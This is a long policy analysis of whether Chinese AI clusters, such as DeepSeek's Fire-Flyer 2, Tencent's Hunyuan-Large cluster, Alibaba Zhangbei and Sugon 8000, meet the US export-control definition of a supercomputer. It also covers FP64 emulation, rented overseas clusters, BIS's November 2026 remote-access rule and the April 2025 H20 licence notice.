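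Counting only the ordinary units of the A100s, the cluster has 97 petaflops in FP64 and 195 in FP32, just below both thresholds. But each server also has two 32-core AMD processors. A core of that generation can do 16 FP64 or 32 FP32 calculations per clock tick, so at 2.5 gigahertz each processor adds about 1.3 teraflops in FP64 and 2.6 in FP32. The 2,500 processors bring the totals to about 100.2 and 201.4 petaflops. The cluster would then exceed both thresholds by less than 1 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in the rounded number of servers.

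If the A100s' matrix units are counted, the cluster would pass the speed test more comfortably, with 195 petaflops in FP64 or 1,560 petaflops in TF32. An and colleagues measured 107 teraflops per chip in a TF32 matrix test, which would be 1,070 petaflops across the whole cluster.

To save money on switches, High-Flyer divided the machine into two zones of about 600 servers each, with a limited number of links between them. Its scheduling software allowed at most one job at a time to run across both. It is still hard to argue that the zones are separate systems, because An and colleagues say that jobs needing every server can run efficiently across them. If each zone were a separate system, its chips, about 4,800 in number, would have about 94 petaflops in FP64 on the matrix units and would qualify only if TF32 counted.

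The volume is also uncertain. At IFP's spacing, the servers would take up about 56,300 cubic feet, too much to fit in one envelope of the size the rule allows. An envelope holding as many of them as possible would still qualify if performance were measured in TF32 or on the FP64 matrix units, but not in FP32. High-Flyer might have packed its servers more tightly, since its own comparison found that each drew about 2,500 watts, while Nvidia's A100 server drew 4,200. At six per rack, the servers would take up about 37,600 cubic feet and could fit in one envelope.

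An operator can therefore describe its cluster accurately without making clear whether it meets the definition. Meeting the definition would have mattered even for this older machine, because the control also covers many spare parts.

### Tencent and the argument for a breach

IFP made a stronger accusation against Tencent, the Chinese internet company, than against DeepSeek. It said Tencent had "very likely" breached the control by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model. The model was Hunyuan-Large, which *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) describes as having 389 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), of which 52 billion are active at a time.

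IFP did not have a chip count, so it worked backwards from the amount of computing:

1. Training Hunyuan-Large reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations.
2. An H20 can do at most 148 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, and a real training run achieves only part of that.
3. A cluster just below 2,703 H20s, the limit if TF32 counts, would have needed four to nine months.
4. DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in less than two months, so Tencent probably used a larger cluster.

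The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that Tencent used H20s for the whole run. IFP pointed to a code repository in which Tencent mentioned training on H20s, but acknowledged that its instructions covered only fine-tuning, a much smaller job that adapts a model after its main training. IFP also cited an independent analysis in support. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled a large dataset of AI clusters, identified two Tencent clusters but could not determine their hardware or performance, and it had no entry for the cluster that trained Hunyuan-Large.

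The range of four to nine months depends on how much of the chips' peak speed Tencent used. IFP assumed between 40 and 90 percent and said the true figure was probably much closer to 40. DeepSeek's results for its V3 model support this. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. For V3 that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so each H800 sustained roughly 35 percent of its 16-bit peak. The H20 may do somewhat better because its arithmetic is slow relative to its links, but 90 percent would be extraordinary.

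IFP's paper also gives inconsistent times, four to nine months in the text but 67 to 151 days (about two to five months) in a footnote. The longer times fit about 2,700 chips, and the shorter ones fit about 4,545, which is the limit if only FP32 counts. The shorter times weaken the argument considerably, because five months is a plausible length for a training run.

What's missing is the length of Tencent's run. Assuming that H20s in one cluster did all the training at 40 percent of their peak:

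| Length of run | Chips needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 54 days, as for DeepSeek-V3 | About 12,600 | Above the limit in FP32 and TF32 |
| 151 days | About 4,545 | Just below the FP32 limit |
| 253 days | About 2,700 | Just below the TF32 limit |

If the training run lasted between 151 and 253 days, whether the cluster met the definition depends on whether TF32 performance counts. A longer run is hard to fit into the time available, because analysts first described the H20 in November 2023, Tencent published its paper a year later, and Nvidia had to make and deliver the chips in between. If Tencent used H20s throughout, its cluster therefore probably exceeded the TF32 limit, but it is unclear whether it exceeded the FP32 limit.

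IFP's other argument depends less on TF32. Chinese companies had about 1.3 million H20s on order in April 2025, and IFP calculated that they would have to be split into 494 clusters to keep each one below its limit. Under the FP32 limit, they would still have to be split into 294. IFP argued that companies usually prefer a few big clusters because they are more efficient, particularly for training.

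Buyers wanted many of these chips for inference, meaning running finished models, which groups of a few servers can do independently. Still, a company could put thousands of them on one fast network for convenience, and the definition counts theoretical capacity. At least one of the resulting halls very likely had more than 4,546 connected H20s, though the orders don't show which.

### The largest clusters of 2025 and 2026

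Clusters larger than DeepSeek's were in use by 2024. An and colleagues reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had built one with more than 10,000 GPUs, but did not name the chip. With H800s, it would have had at least 670 petaflops in FP32, and at IFP's spacing it would have met the definition even if its volume were measured up to a 13-foot ceiling. With A100s or A800s, it would have presented much the same problems as Fire-Flyer 2.

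By 2025 there was a much bigger site at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies data centres through satellite images and other public records, estimates in *Alibaba Zhangbei* that the site has as much AI computing power as 32,000 H100s and that Alibaba equipped it with H20s. An H100 is about 6.7 times as fast as an H20 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the site would have roughly 214,000 H20s, with a total of about 9,400 petaflops in FP32.

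Another Epoch AI table gives 66,000 H100-equivalents for the same site in September 2025. If the chips are H20s, the lower estimate fits the site's 169 megawatts better. It leaves about 790 watts for each chip and its share of the server and network. The higher estimate leaves about 380 watts, which is less than Nvidia's rating of roughly 400 watts for the chip alone.

A site total doesn't show how much of the computing power belongs to one system. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. But to keep every cluster at Zhangbei below the FP32 limit by number of chips alone, Alibaba would have to divide the H20s among at least 48 separate systems. The site therefore very likely contains at least one supercomputer if the envelope stops at the top of the racks. If the envelope extends to a 13-foot ceiling, though,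 H20s at IFP's spacing reach only about 175 petaflops of FP32 per envelope, however large the hall is. Even Zhangbei could then fall outside the definition unless TF32 counted.

Sugon's newest machine, the Sugon 8000, is easier to classify. It has 100,000 Chinese AI accelerators in a 2,000-square-metre facility in Zhengzhou, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing*, which dates its completion to 10 July 2026. If Sugon spread the accelerators evenly, about 29,700 would stand on 6,400 square feet, the floor area in BIS's example. Each would need only 6.7 teraflops in FP32, or 3.4 in FP64, for that part of the machine to meet the definition. Measuring to a 13-foot ceiling would double those thresholds, but Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, would still exceed them. Sugon designed the machine for high-precision science as well as AI, so its accelerators almost certainly exceed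 them too.

The public figures leave more doubt about the Envision Galaxy Campus in Inner Mongolia, which opened in August 2026. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* gives its area as 120,000 square metres and reports that the company says it can support a million GPUs. That averages about 5,000 GPUs per 6,400 square feet, so each would need about 40 teraflops in FP32 to meet the definition. At that density, H20s would just qualify, but A800s would not. The computer halls are probably denser than the campus as a whole, but the million GPUs are the site's capacity, not the number already installed.

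JD Cloud and the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads announced plans in September 2026 for another 100,000-GPU cluster, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Whether it meets the definition once built will depend on the chips' speed and spacing.

| Cluster | FP32 petaflops | TF32 petaflops | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 405 H800s, 1,283 A800s or 2,703 H20s | Below 200 | Below 200 | No, unless sparsity counts |
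| DeepSeek-V3 | 137 | 1,013 | Only if TF32 counts |
| Fire-Flyer 2 | 195, or about 201 with server processors | 1,560 | Depends on several readings |
| Hunyuan-Large | Unknown | Unknown | Probably if TF32 counts and H20s did all the training |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | About 9,400 across the site | About 15,800 across the site | Very likely, unless only FP32 counts and the ceiling sets the height |
| Sugon 8000 | Not published | Not published | Almost certainly |

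The table leaves out the literal reading, under which the rule does not apply at all to a machine larger than the envelope. On that reading, a hall-sized machine at Zhangbei and Sugon 8000 could both fall outside the rule. A cluster of 3,000 to 3,900 H800s in one hall at IFP's spacing would be a supercomputer on any of these readings, because it meets the FP32 threshold and fits in the envelope even when its volume is measured up to a 13-foot ceiling.

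Sugon says all the key components of its machine, from chips to storage and networking, are domestic (Zhang, 2026, *China launches domestically developed 100,000-card AI computing cluster*). If so, the Chinese AI cluster that most clearly matches BIS's idea of a supercomputer may contain few or no parts that an American supplier could have needed a licence to provide.

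## Does the definition hold as chips and data centres change?

The definition still describes a large scientific machine, but it has become an unreliable guide to how much AI training a cluster can do. Since BIS set the definition's thresholds in October 2022, Nvidia has nearly removed FP64 from a mainstream AI chip, a few dozen cabinets have become enough to count as a "supercomputer", and Chinese companies have rented large clusters in countries where the definition doesn't apply. BIS responded to the rentals in November 2026 with a separate rule that measures computing power differently.

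### The decline of FP64 in AI chips

Nvidia first cut FP64 to about 1 teraflop in chips for China, the H800 and the H20. In 2025 it began shipping a similarly limited chip, the B300, to its other customers. The B300 does 1.3 teraflops in FP64, compared with about 40 for the earlier B200. Lockwood describes the B300 as having "essentially no FP64 performance". Reducing FP64 let Nvidia make 4-bit arithmetic up to 50 percent faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025).

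The decline hasn't been steady. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, is back up to 33 teraflops. AMD has gone the other way, from 78.6 teraflops on its MI355X to 5 on its MI455X, according to figures collected in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* by Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), who all work at AMD.

Nvidia sells its recent chips in racks of 72. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds, in petaflops. The last column is the 16-bit speed, without sparsity, of a cluster that has just reached the FP32 limit.

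| Rack | FP64 per rack | Racks to reach 100 in FP64 | FP32 per rack | Racks to reach 200 in FP32 | 16-bit speed at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 (B200 chips) | 2.88 | 35 | 5.76 | 35 | 6,300 |
| GB300 (B300 chips) | 0.1 | 1,000 | 6 | 34 | 6,120 |
| Vera Rubin | 2.4 | 42 | 9.36 | 22 | 6,340 |

An operator could connect almost 72,000 B300s before reaching the FP64 limit. The FP32 limit applies at 34 racks, so it now determines whether nearly all AI clusters are covered. But FP32 is a loose proxy for AI capacity. At the FP32 limit, a cluster of H20s has about 670 petaflops in 16 bits, and a cluster of Rubin racks has more than nine times as much. Chip designers could also cut FP32 next. An A100 is 16 times as fast in 16 bits as in FP32, and a Rubin chip is about 31 times as fast.

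The FP64 figure may have become more informative for weapons simulation. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 calculations from scientific programs on AMD's MI350X generation and found that memory speed limited most of them. Newer AI chips have faster memory but slower FP64, so the researchers project that FP64 speed would limit about 50 of the calculations on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. A hall with 34 GB300 racks is legally a supercomputer, but its 3.4 petaflops of FP64 would make it poorly suited to simulating warheads.

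### Does emulated FP64 count?

Programmers can get FP64 results from units that only do 8-bit arithmetic. The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, which works on matrix multiplication. It is like multiplying 1,234 by 5,678 on a calculator that accepts only two-digit numbers. You split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, do four small multiplications, and add the results with the right number of zeros. As *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) explains, the scheme splits each FP64 matrix into several low-precision "slices" chosen so that every small product is exact. A newer version uses remainders instead of slices. It divides the scaled numbers by several divisors, multiplies the remainders, and works back to the one answer that fits all the results.

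This takes many multiplications, but chips do 8-bit ones very quickly. A B200's matrix units do about 37 teraflops in FP64 and 4,500 in 8-bit formats, according to *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026). Nvidia's standard mathematics library already includes the method, as *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes. Nvidia's table for Rubin, reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, lists 14.4 petaflops of emulated FP64 per rack and 2.4 of native FP64. If the emulated figure counts, seven racks reach the FP64 limit instead of 42.

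The best argument for counting emulated FP64 speed rests on BIS's phrase "maximum theoretical compute capacity" and on a manufacturer's specification that lists the speed under FP64. However, a peak speed normally describes what a chip's circuits can do. BIS's *Part 772* defines the older measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, as the rate at which computers "perform 64-bit or larger floating point additions and multiplications", and the matrix units of a chip that emulates FP64 perform none of these operations.

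If emulation counted, a machine's legal size would also depend on its software. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) describes an 8-bit version that needs 37 passes for each FP64 product. A GB300 rack can do about 360 petaflops in 8 bits without sparsity, so it could emulate at most about 9.7 petaflops of FP64. At that rate, eleven racks would exceed the limit, compared with 1,000 using native arithmetic. A method that needed half as many passes would reduce the number to six, with no change to the hardware.

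Emulation is also less useful for simulation than the headline speeds suggest. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 10 percent of scientific computing consists of the large, dense matrix multiplications that emulation needs. Their test programs included compressible fluid flow and neutron transport, which both matter in nuclear weapons work. Even for suitable problems, the 8-bit integer version beat native FP64 on the B200 and MI355X only for matrices of about 4,096 rows or more, and it roughly tripled the memory needed for the largest ones. AMD has a commercial reason to play down Nvidia's emulated figures, though its own MI455X has even less native FP64 than Rubin. The definition is better read as excluding emulation, but BIS would have to say so.

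### What 200 petaflops amounts to now

BIS chose figures that suited national machines. Reaching the FP32 limit of 200 petaflops took 321 racks of A100s, but now takes 22 racks of Rubin chips, or two if TF32 counts. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, so the 1,584 chips in those 22 racks would use about 4 megawatts. The full data centre would reach 26 times the FP32 limit. Japan's planned national AI system, which Nvidia says will have 27,500 Rubin chips, would reach about 18 times the limit.

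A start-up can now afford a machine close to this size. INF Tech, a Shanghai company, got access to 32 GB200 racks in Indonesia in a deal worth up to $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. By Nvidia's figures, those racks together have about 184 petaflops in FP32 and 92 in FP64. Three more would have put the system over both limits, though officials said in 2022 that they meant to restrict only China's most advanced systems.

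The supercomputer control doesn't cover such racks themselves, but it requires a licence for the ordinary parts around them once a supplier knows that the hall qualifies. As chips get faster, even a small hall can qualify. The size needed has fallen more slowly for clusters of H20s, which still needed more than 4,500 chips to reach the threshold in FP32.

One argument for leaving the numbers alone is that a warhead simulation that needed 100 petaflops in 2022 needs no more in 2026, and is no less dangerous because other computers have improved. This argument is weaker for AI, because BIS was worried about China taking the lead, and a lead depends on what everyone else has. Raising the limit would restore its original focus on exceptional machines but would also exempt more AI clusters, so a single figure can't both target exceptional machines and cover AI clusters for long.

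### Denser racks and scattered sites

The volume test left doubt about A800 clusters, but it leaves little about new hardware. At IFP's spacing, 22 Rubin racks fill about 4,000 cubic feet, less than a tenth of the envelope. Measuring to a 13-foot ceiling raises this to about 7,400. To exceed the envelope by spreading the racks out, an operator would have to give each one roughly 300 square feet of floor.

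Dense racks also make it easier to draw one envelope around two neighbouring halls, because most of the permitted volume is now spare.

Operators can still stay outside the definition by splitting a cluster between distant sites. If an operator puts 20 Rubin racks in each of three cities, they have about 560 petaflops in FP32 altogether, but each site has only 187, which is below the 200-petaflop threshold. The three sites can still train one model. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a complete copy, works on different data, and then exchanges its proposed adjustments with the others. For a model the size of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which has 389 billion parameters, one set of adjustments in 16 bits is about 780 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second line takes 16 seconds to carry that, and ten lines take less than two. The shorter delay is tolerable if each training step takes ten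 or twenty seconds, and operators can also compress the adjustments or exchange them less often. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across more than one data centre in 2023.

In a reply published the same year, BIS excluded computers connected over long distances. This made sense for a supercomputer, but it left out a way of training AI that was already in use. Splitting a cluster does get more cumbersome as chips improve and the limit stays the same. An operator with 40,000 Rubin chips would need 27 separate halls to keep each hall below 200 petaflops.

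### Clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad

The larger gap is that the control depends on where the cluster is. The INF Tech racks were in Indonesia, so adding three more would have made no legal difference under the supercomputer control. ByteDance arranged to use 500 GB200 racks in Malaysia belonging to the cloud company Aolani, a project worth more than $2.5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). The racks would provide about 2,900 petaflops in FP32, more than 14 times the limit. Nvidia said the arrangement complied with the export rules of the time.

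BIS (2025) had already tried to discourage such deals in a policy statement of 13 May 2025. It warned that a supplier might need a licence to sell advanced chips to a cloud company that would train AI models for a customer headquartered in China. A cloud company that began using chips it already had for this purpose might also need a licence, as might an American who helped. The statement set no minimum size. But the requirement applied only if the party also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a chip distributor will rarely know whether a chatbot will be used that way.

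The legal difficulty was that BIS had not treated cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote use directly. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), but the Senate had not passed it by late November 2026. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three other chip bills for the annual defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the remote access bill was not included.

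BIS created section 744.24 of the EAR in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China or another covered country access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' TPP scores. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this to 758 H100s, five GB200 racks or four GB300 racks. Meeting the supercomputer definition in FP32 takes about 3,000 H100s, 35 GB200 racks or 34 GB300 racks.

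The new rule also drops the envelope. It adds up "linked data centers", which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as including digitally linked sites that share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole. Linked sites in three cities would therefore count together. Data centres already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. ByteDance's 500 racks come to about 1.3 billion TPP, more than a hundred times the threshold. The rule excludes computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which could exempt TikTok's video feed but not the training of a language model.

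WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this, since BIS had supported the unpassed bill. The rule does not cover computing rented from data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. It also does not cover foreign data centres that use chips like the H20, which fall below the 3A090 thresholds.

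### What could BIS measure instead?

| Measure | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total 16-bit speed, or TPP | AI clusters with little FP64 or FP32 | Differences in memory and networks that affect useful speed |
| Number of chips | Large projects, even with slow chips | Small clusters of very fast chips |
| Electrical power | Large sites, including inefficient Chinese ones | Efficient clusters of a few megawatts |
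| Network bandwidth | Clusters wired for training | Sites that run finished models, and training methods that communicate less |

TPP would be the easiest replacement because it fits the existing definition. Multiplying 100,000 teraflops by 64 bits gives 6.4 million, and so does multiplying 200,000 by 32. A cluster limit of 6.4 million TPP would therefore keep both present limits and add an equivalent limit of 400 petaflops in 16 bits. It would apply at 405 H800s or 2,703 H20s, the same numbers as if TF32 counted as single precision, so BIS could settle the dispute over TF32 without deciding how to classify it. A limit on 16-bit speed alone would be simpler but could miss a scientific machine whose processors are fast only in FP64.

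But TPP would become outdated even faster than FP32 petaflops, because designers are improving low-precision arithmetic most quickly. One Rubin rack already scores about 10 million TPP based on its 8-bit speed. BIS has also had trouble keeping such limits in place. The AI Diffusion rule would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

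Counting chips is appealing because the number is on the invoice, but chips differ widely in performance. A Rubin chip does 27 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H20. The count also depends on the definition of a chip. Lockwood's notes on Rubin quote an earlier name for its rack, NVL144, from when Nvidia counted the two large pieces of silicon in each package separately. Nvidia now counts each package once and calls the rack NVL72.

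Electrical power changes less from one generation to the next. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells suppliers to give extra scrutiny to data centres that can run advanced servers at 10 megawatts or more. At Nvidia's planning figure, 10 megawatts runs about 4,000 Rubin chips. At the 790 watts per chip estimated for Alibaba's Zhangbei site, it runs about 12,700 H20s, which together have less than an eighth of the Rubin chips' combined 16-bit speed. Power works better as a reason to ask questions, as BIS uses it, than as a licence threshold. Many data centres use 10 megawatts without training any AI, while a cluster of 4,546 H20s or one of 22 Rubin racks would use only about 4 megawatts and fall below the threshold.

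BIS has already tried limiting network bandwidth on single chips. Nvidia designed the A800 to avoid that limit, and in October 2023 BIS replaced link speed in the chip limit with performance density, meaning performance relative to chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. A limit on a whole cluster's network would be harder to avoid with one redesigned chip, and it would distinguish a training cluster from a hall of independent servers better than any of the other measures. BIS would still have to specify which connections count, because the 72 chips in a GB300 rack exchange data at up to 130 terabytes a second within the cabinet, by Nvidia's figures.

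## How was the rule enforced, and why was it used against the H20?

Between October 2022 and April 2025, the US government does not appear to have publicly penalised or charged anyone for breaching the supercomputer control. The control's one prominent use came in April 2025, when BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. But the requirement applied to every H20, even one bought for a single server. BIS also defined the restricted chips by how fast they move data, which is not part of the definition of a supercomputer.

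### Which cases did the government bring?

Most of the large public cases over computing exports to China have depended on who the customer was. In April 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for supplying Huawei. This was the largest standalone non-criminal penalty in BIS's history, according to JD Supra. BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, which covers October 2024 to September 2025 and a few later cases, describes others like it.

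| Company | Goods | Customer | BIS penalty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | 7.4 million hard drives | Huawei | $300 million | Entity List, through a foreign direct product rule |
| Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, 2025 | Power-control parts | Huawei | $4.25 million | Entity List |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design tools | NUDT | $95 million | Entity List |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chip-making equipment | A listed organisation | $252 million | Entity List |

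The case against Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, is the closest to a supercomputer case. BIS (2025) announced the penalty under a headline about "military supercomputers". The customer was NUDT, a university that BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015 for building such machines. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center, and installed equipment on its campus. The head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters.

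Cadence stopped these exports in early 2021, about twenty months before the supercomputer control took effect. The control would not have covered the goods anyway, because BIS classified them under 3B991, 3D991, 3E991 and EAR99, none of which is on the supercomputer list. The government had to prove that Cadence knew who its customer was. Under the supercomputer control, it would have had to prove that the machine was big enough, that the goods were going into it, and that Cadence knew both when it shipped them.

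That difference probably explains much of the enforcement record. The organisations most likely to build a huge scientific supercomputer were already on the Entity List, so investigators usually had an easier charge to bring.

Two later criminal cases involve AI hardware. Mondaq's *United States Government Steps Up Prosecutions of Illegal Export of Supercomputing Technologies* describes an indictment of four people over chips sent to China. It notes that the October 2022 rule also restricts supercomputer end uses, but the charges are for exporting without licences, smuggling and money laundering. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS's account doesn't mention what kind of machine the servers were for.

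BIS lists 65 criminal convictions and 53 administrative actions for the 2025 fiscal year, and it describes none of them as based on the supercomputer end use. This is only weak evidence that suppliers obeyed the control. BIS also sent 455 unpublished warning letters that year, and it could have refused a licence for a Chinese supercomputer without the public knowing. Cases are also slow. Cadence settled more than four years after its last illegal transfer, and at that pace a 2023 sale of H800s might not lead to a public case until 2027 or later.

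### The $16 billion order

By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. Using an average price of about $12,000, IFP estimated the order at 1.33 million chips, enough to more than double the number of H20s in China. The buyers would have had to split these chips into 494 clusters, or about 165 per company, to stay below the limit if TF32 counts.

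The argument doesn't depend much on the chip's price. At $20,000 each, the order would be for 800,000 chips, and the buyers would still need to split them into 176 clusters to stay below the FP32 limit. Even if most of the 1.33 million chips were used for inference in small groups, a single hall with 5,000 of them, less than half a percent, would exceed that limit.

Showing that Nvidia broke the rule is harder, because it would have had to know that the chips it was shipping were destined for a supercomputer. The order was so large that some of the chips would very likely go into one, but nobody could tell from its size which chips those would be. IFP argued that the order was at least a red flag, so Nvidia had a duty to ask its customers what they were building.

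IFP proposed that BIS send one of two letters. A "red flag" letter would leave the sale legal but prevent Nvidia from claiming it hadn't noticed the problem. An is-informed letter would require a licence immediately. The order-size argument supports the is-informed letter much better, because BIS needs to find only an unacceptable risk to send one.

### What did the government tell Nvidia?

BIS had already chosen the second option when IFP's paper came out. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed on 15 April, states that the government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. IFP cites web pages it consulted on 15 April, so its public appeal cannot have prompted the government's decision. Others had evidently been pressing for a restriction, because an NPR headline from 9 April, which IFP also cites,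 reported that the administration was backing off a crackdown on the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago.

According to the filing, the licence requirement covered exports to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), the other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them. The government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China".

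Those words closely follow the notice power in section 744.23(b), which refers to an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a supercomputer. Neither Nvidia nor the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the notice. The law firm Miller & Chevalier concluded in *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* that BIS had apparently sent is-informed letters to both Nvidia and its rival AMD. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips were also covered.

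Nvidia warned investors to expect up to about $5.5 billion in charges for H20 stock and for purchases it had already committed to. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter.

### How a rule about clusters became a limit on single chips

Nvidia's filing describes the restricted products as the H20 and any other chip that matches its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read and write its own memory, and interconnect bandwidth is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The supercomputer definition does not include either measure.

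| | Supercomputer control | April 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | FP64 or FP32 speed of a whole machine | Memory and interconnect bandwidth of one chip |
| Smallest quantity covered | One part, if it is for a big enough machine | One chip, for any purpose |
| Where | The supercomputer is in China or another covered country | The chip is going there, or to a company based there |
| What the seller must know | That the item is for a supercomputer | Nothing about the buyer's machine |

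The notice required Nvidia to get a licence for shipments that hadn't needed one before, such as a single H20 for a Shanghai start-up with one server. It also covered H20s for a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia, although the supercomputer control doesn't apply to machines there. BIS could justify including those chips by the risk that they would be diverted to China, but that is a weaker reason than the likely use of a chip delivered to Beijing.

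Intel told its Chinese customers that chips would need a licence if they had a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, an input-output bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700, according to The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, nearly three times the first limit. Intel's limits are stricter than the threshold Nvidia described when it reported its own notice. A chip with half the H20's memory and interconnect bandwidth would fall below the threshold Nvidia described but exceed two of Intel's three limits.

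Memory bandwidth is a better way to identify chips good at inference than supercomputer chips. A language model writes an answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory. The chip often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. Nvidia had slowed the H20's arithmetic but gave it faster memory than the H100, about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. IFP put the H20 at 20 percent faster than the H100 for inference, almost exactly the ratio between their memory speeds.

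IFP had recommended a published rule adding memory bandwidth to the chip limits. It also pointed out that BIS already restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own but not memory attached to a chip such as the H20. The notice closed much of that gap. So the government was most likely worried about the H20 as an AI chip and used the supercomputer control because it was a quick legal way to restrict it. Miller & Chevalier thought BIS probably wanted to stop Chinese companies from stockpiling while it worked out a new policy.

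BIS had done something similar in August 2022, when it told Nvidia that the A100 and H100 needed licences for China and Russia. That time it cited the risk of military use, and six weeks later it limited such chips in the published October 2022 rule. In 2025 it might have struggled to make the military argument about an order from three consumer internet companies, whereas a test based on size also applies to commercial buyers.

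The April 2025 limit did not get the same follow-up. BIS's list of its regulatory changes from January to September 2025 contains no rule on chip bandwidth. The restriction was therefore uneven, because a notice binds only the companies that receive it. A distributor with H20s in stock but no notice would still have been under the ordinary rule, and would have needed a licence only if it knew about a supercomputer or another restricted use.

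### Had Nvidia broken the rule?

After Nvidia's disclosure, IFP wrote in an editor's note added to its paper that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports "violate" the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia didn't report this in its filing. It mentioned a risk that someone may use the chips in a supercomputer, and a licence requirement for future exports.

The difference between a violation and a finding of risk matters to Nvidia because a violation can bring penalties for past sales, and Nvidia had sold about a million H20s in China. A finding of risk only requires the company to apply for a licence from then on. The government may have believed that earlier sales were illegal and chosen to act only on later ones, but there is no public sign that it did.

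BIS's annual report also counts against IFP's reading. In it, BIS lists the H20 restriction among its achievements in expanding export controls, and lists its penalties separately under enforcement. BIS also says the Biden administration had allowed the chip to be exported "unlicensed and uncontrolled". It would be strange for BIS to call those sales "uncontrolled" if it thought the supercomputer control already prohibited most of them. However, the passage is partly a political attack on the previous administration, so its wording may not be a careful legal judgment.

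### What did Nvidia object to?

Nvidia did not publicly dispute the supercomputer risk. It declined to comment beyond its filing, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. It was unlikely to win quickly in court, because the 2018 export control law exempts BIS's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

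Nvidia objected to the policy itself. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia could not cut down the H20's generation of chips any further to comply. Huang also argued over many months that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

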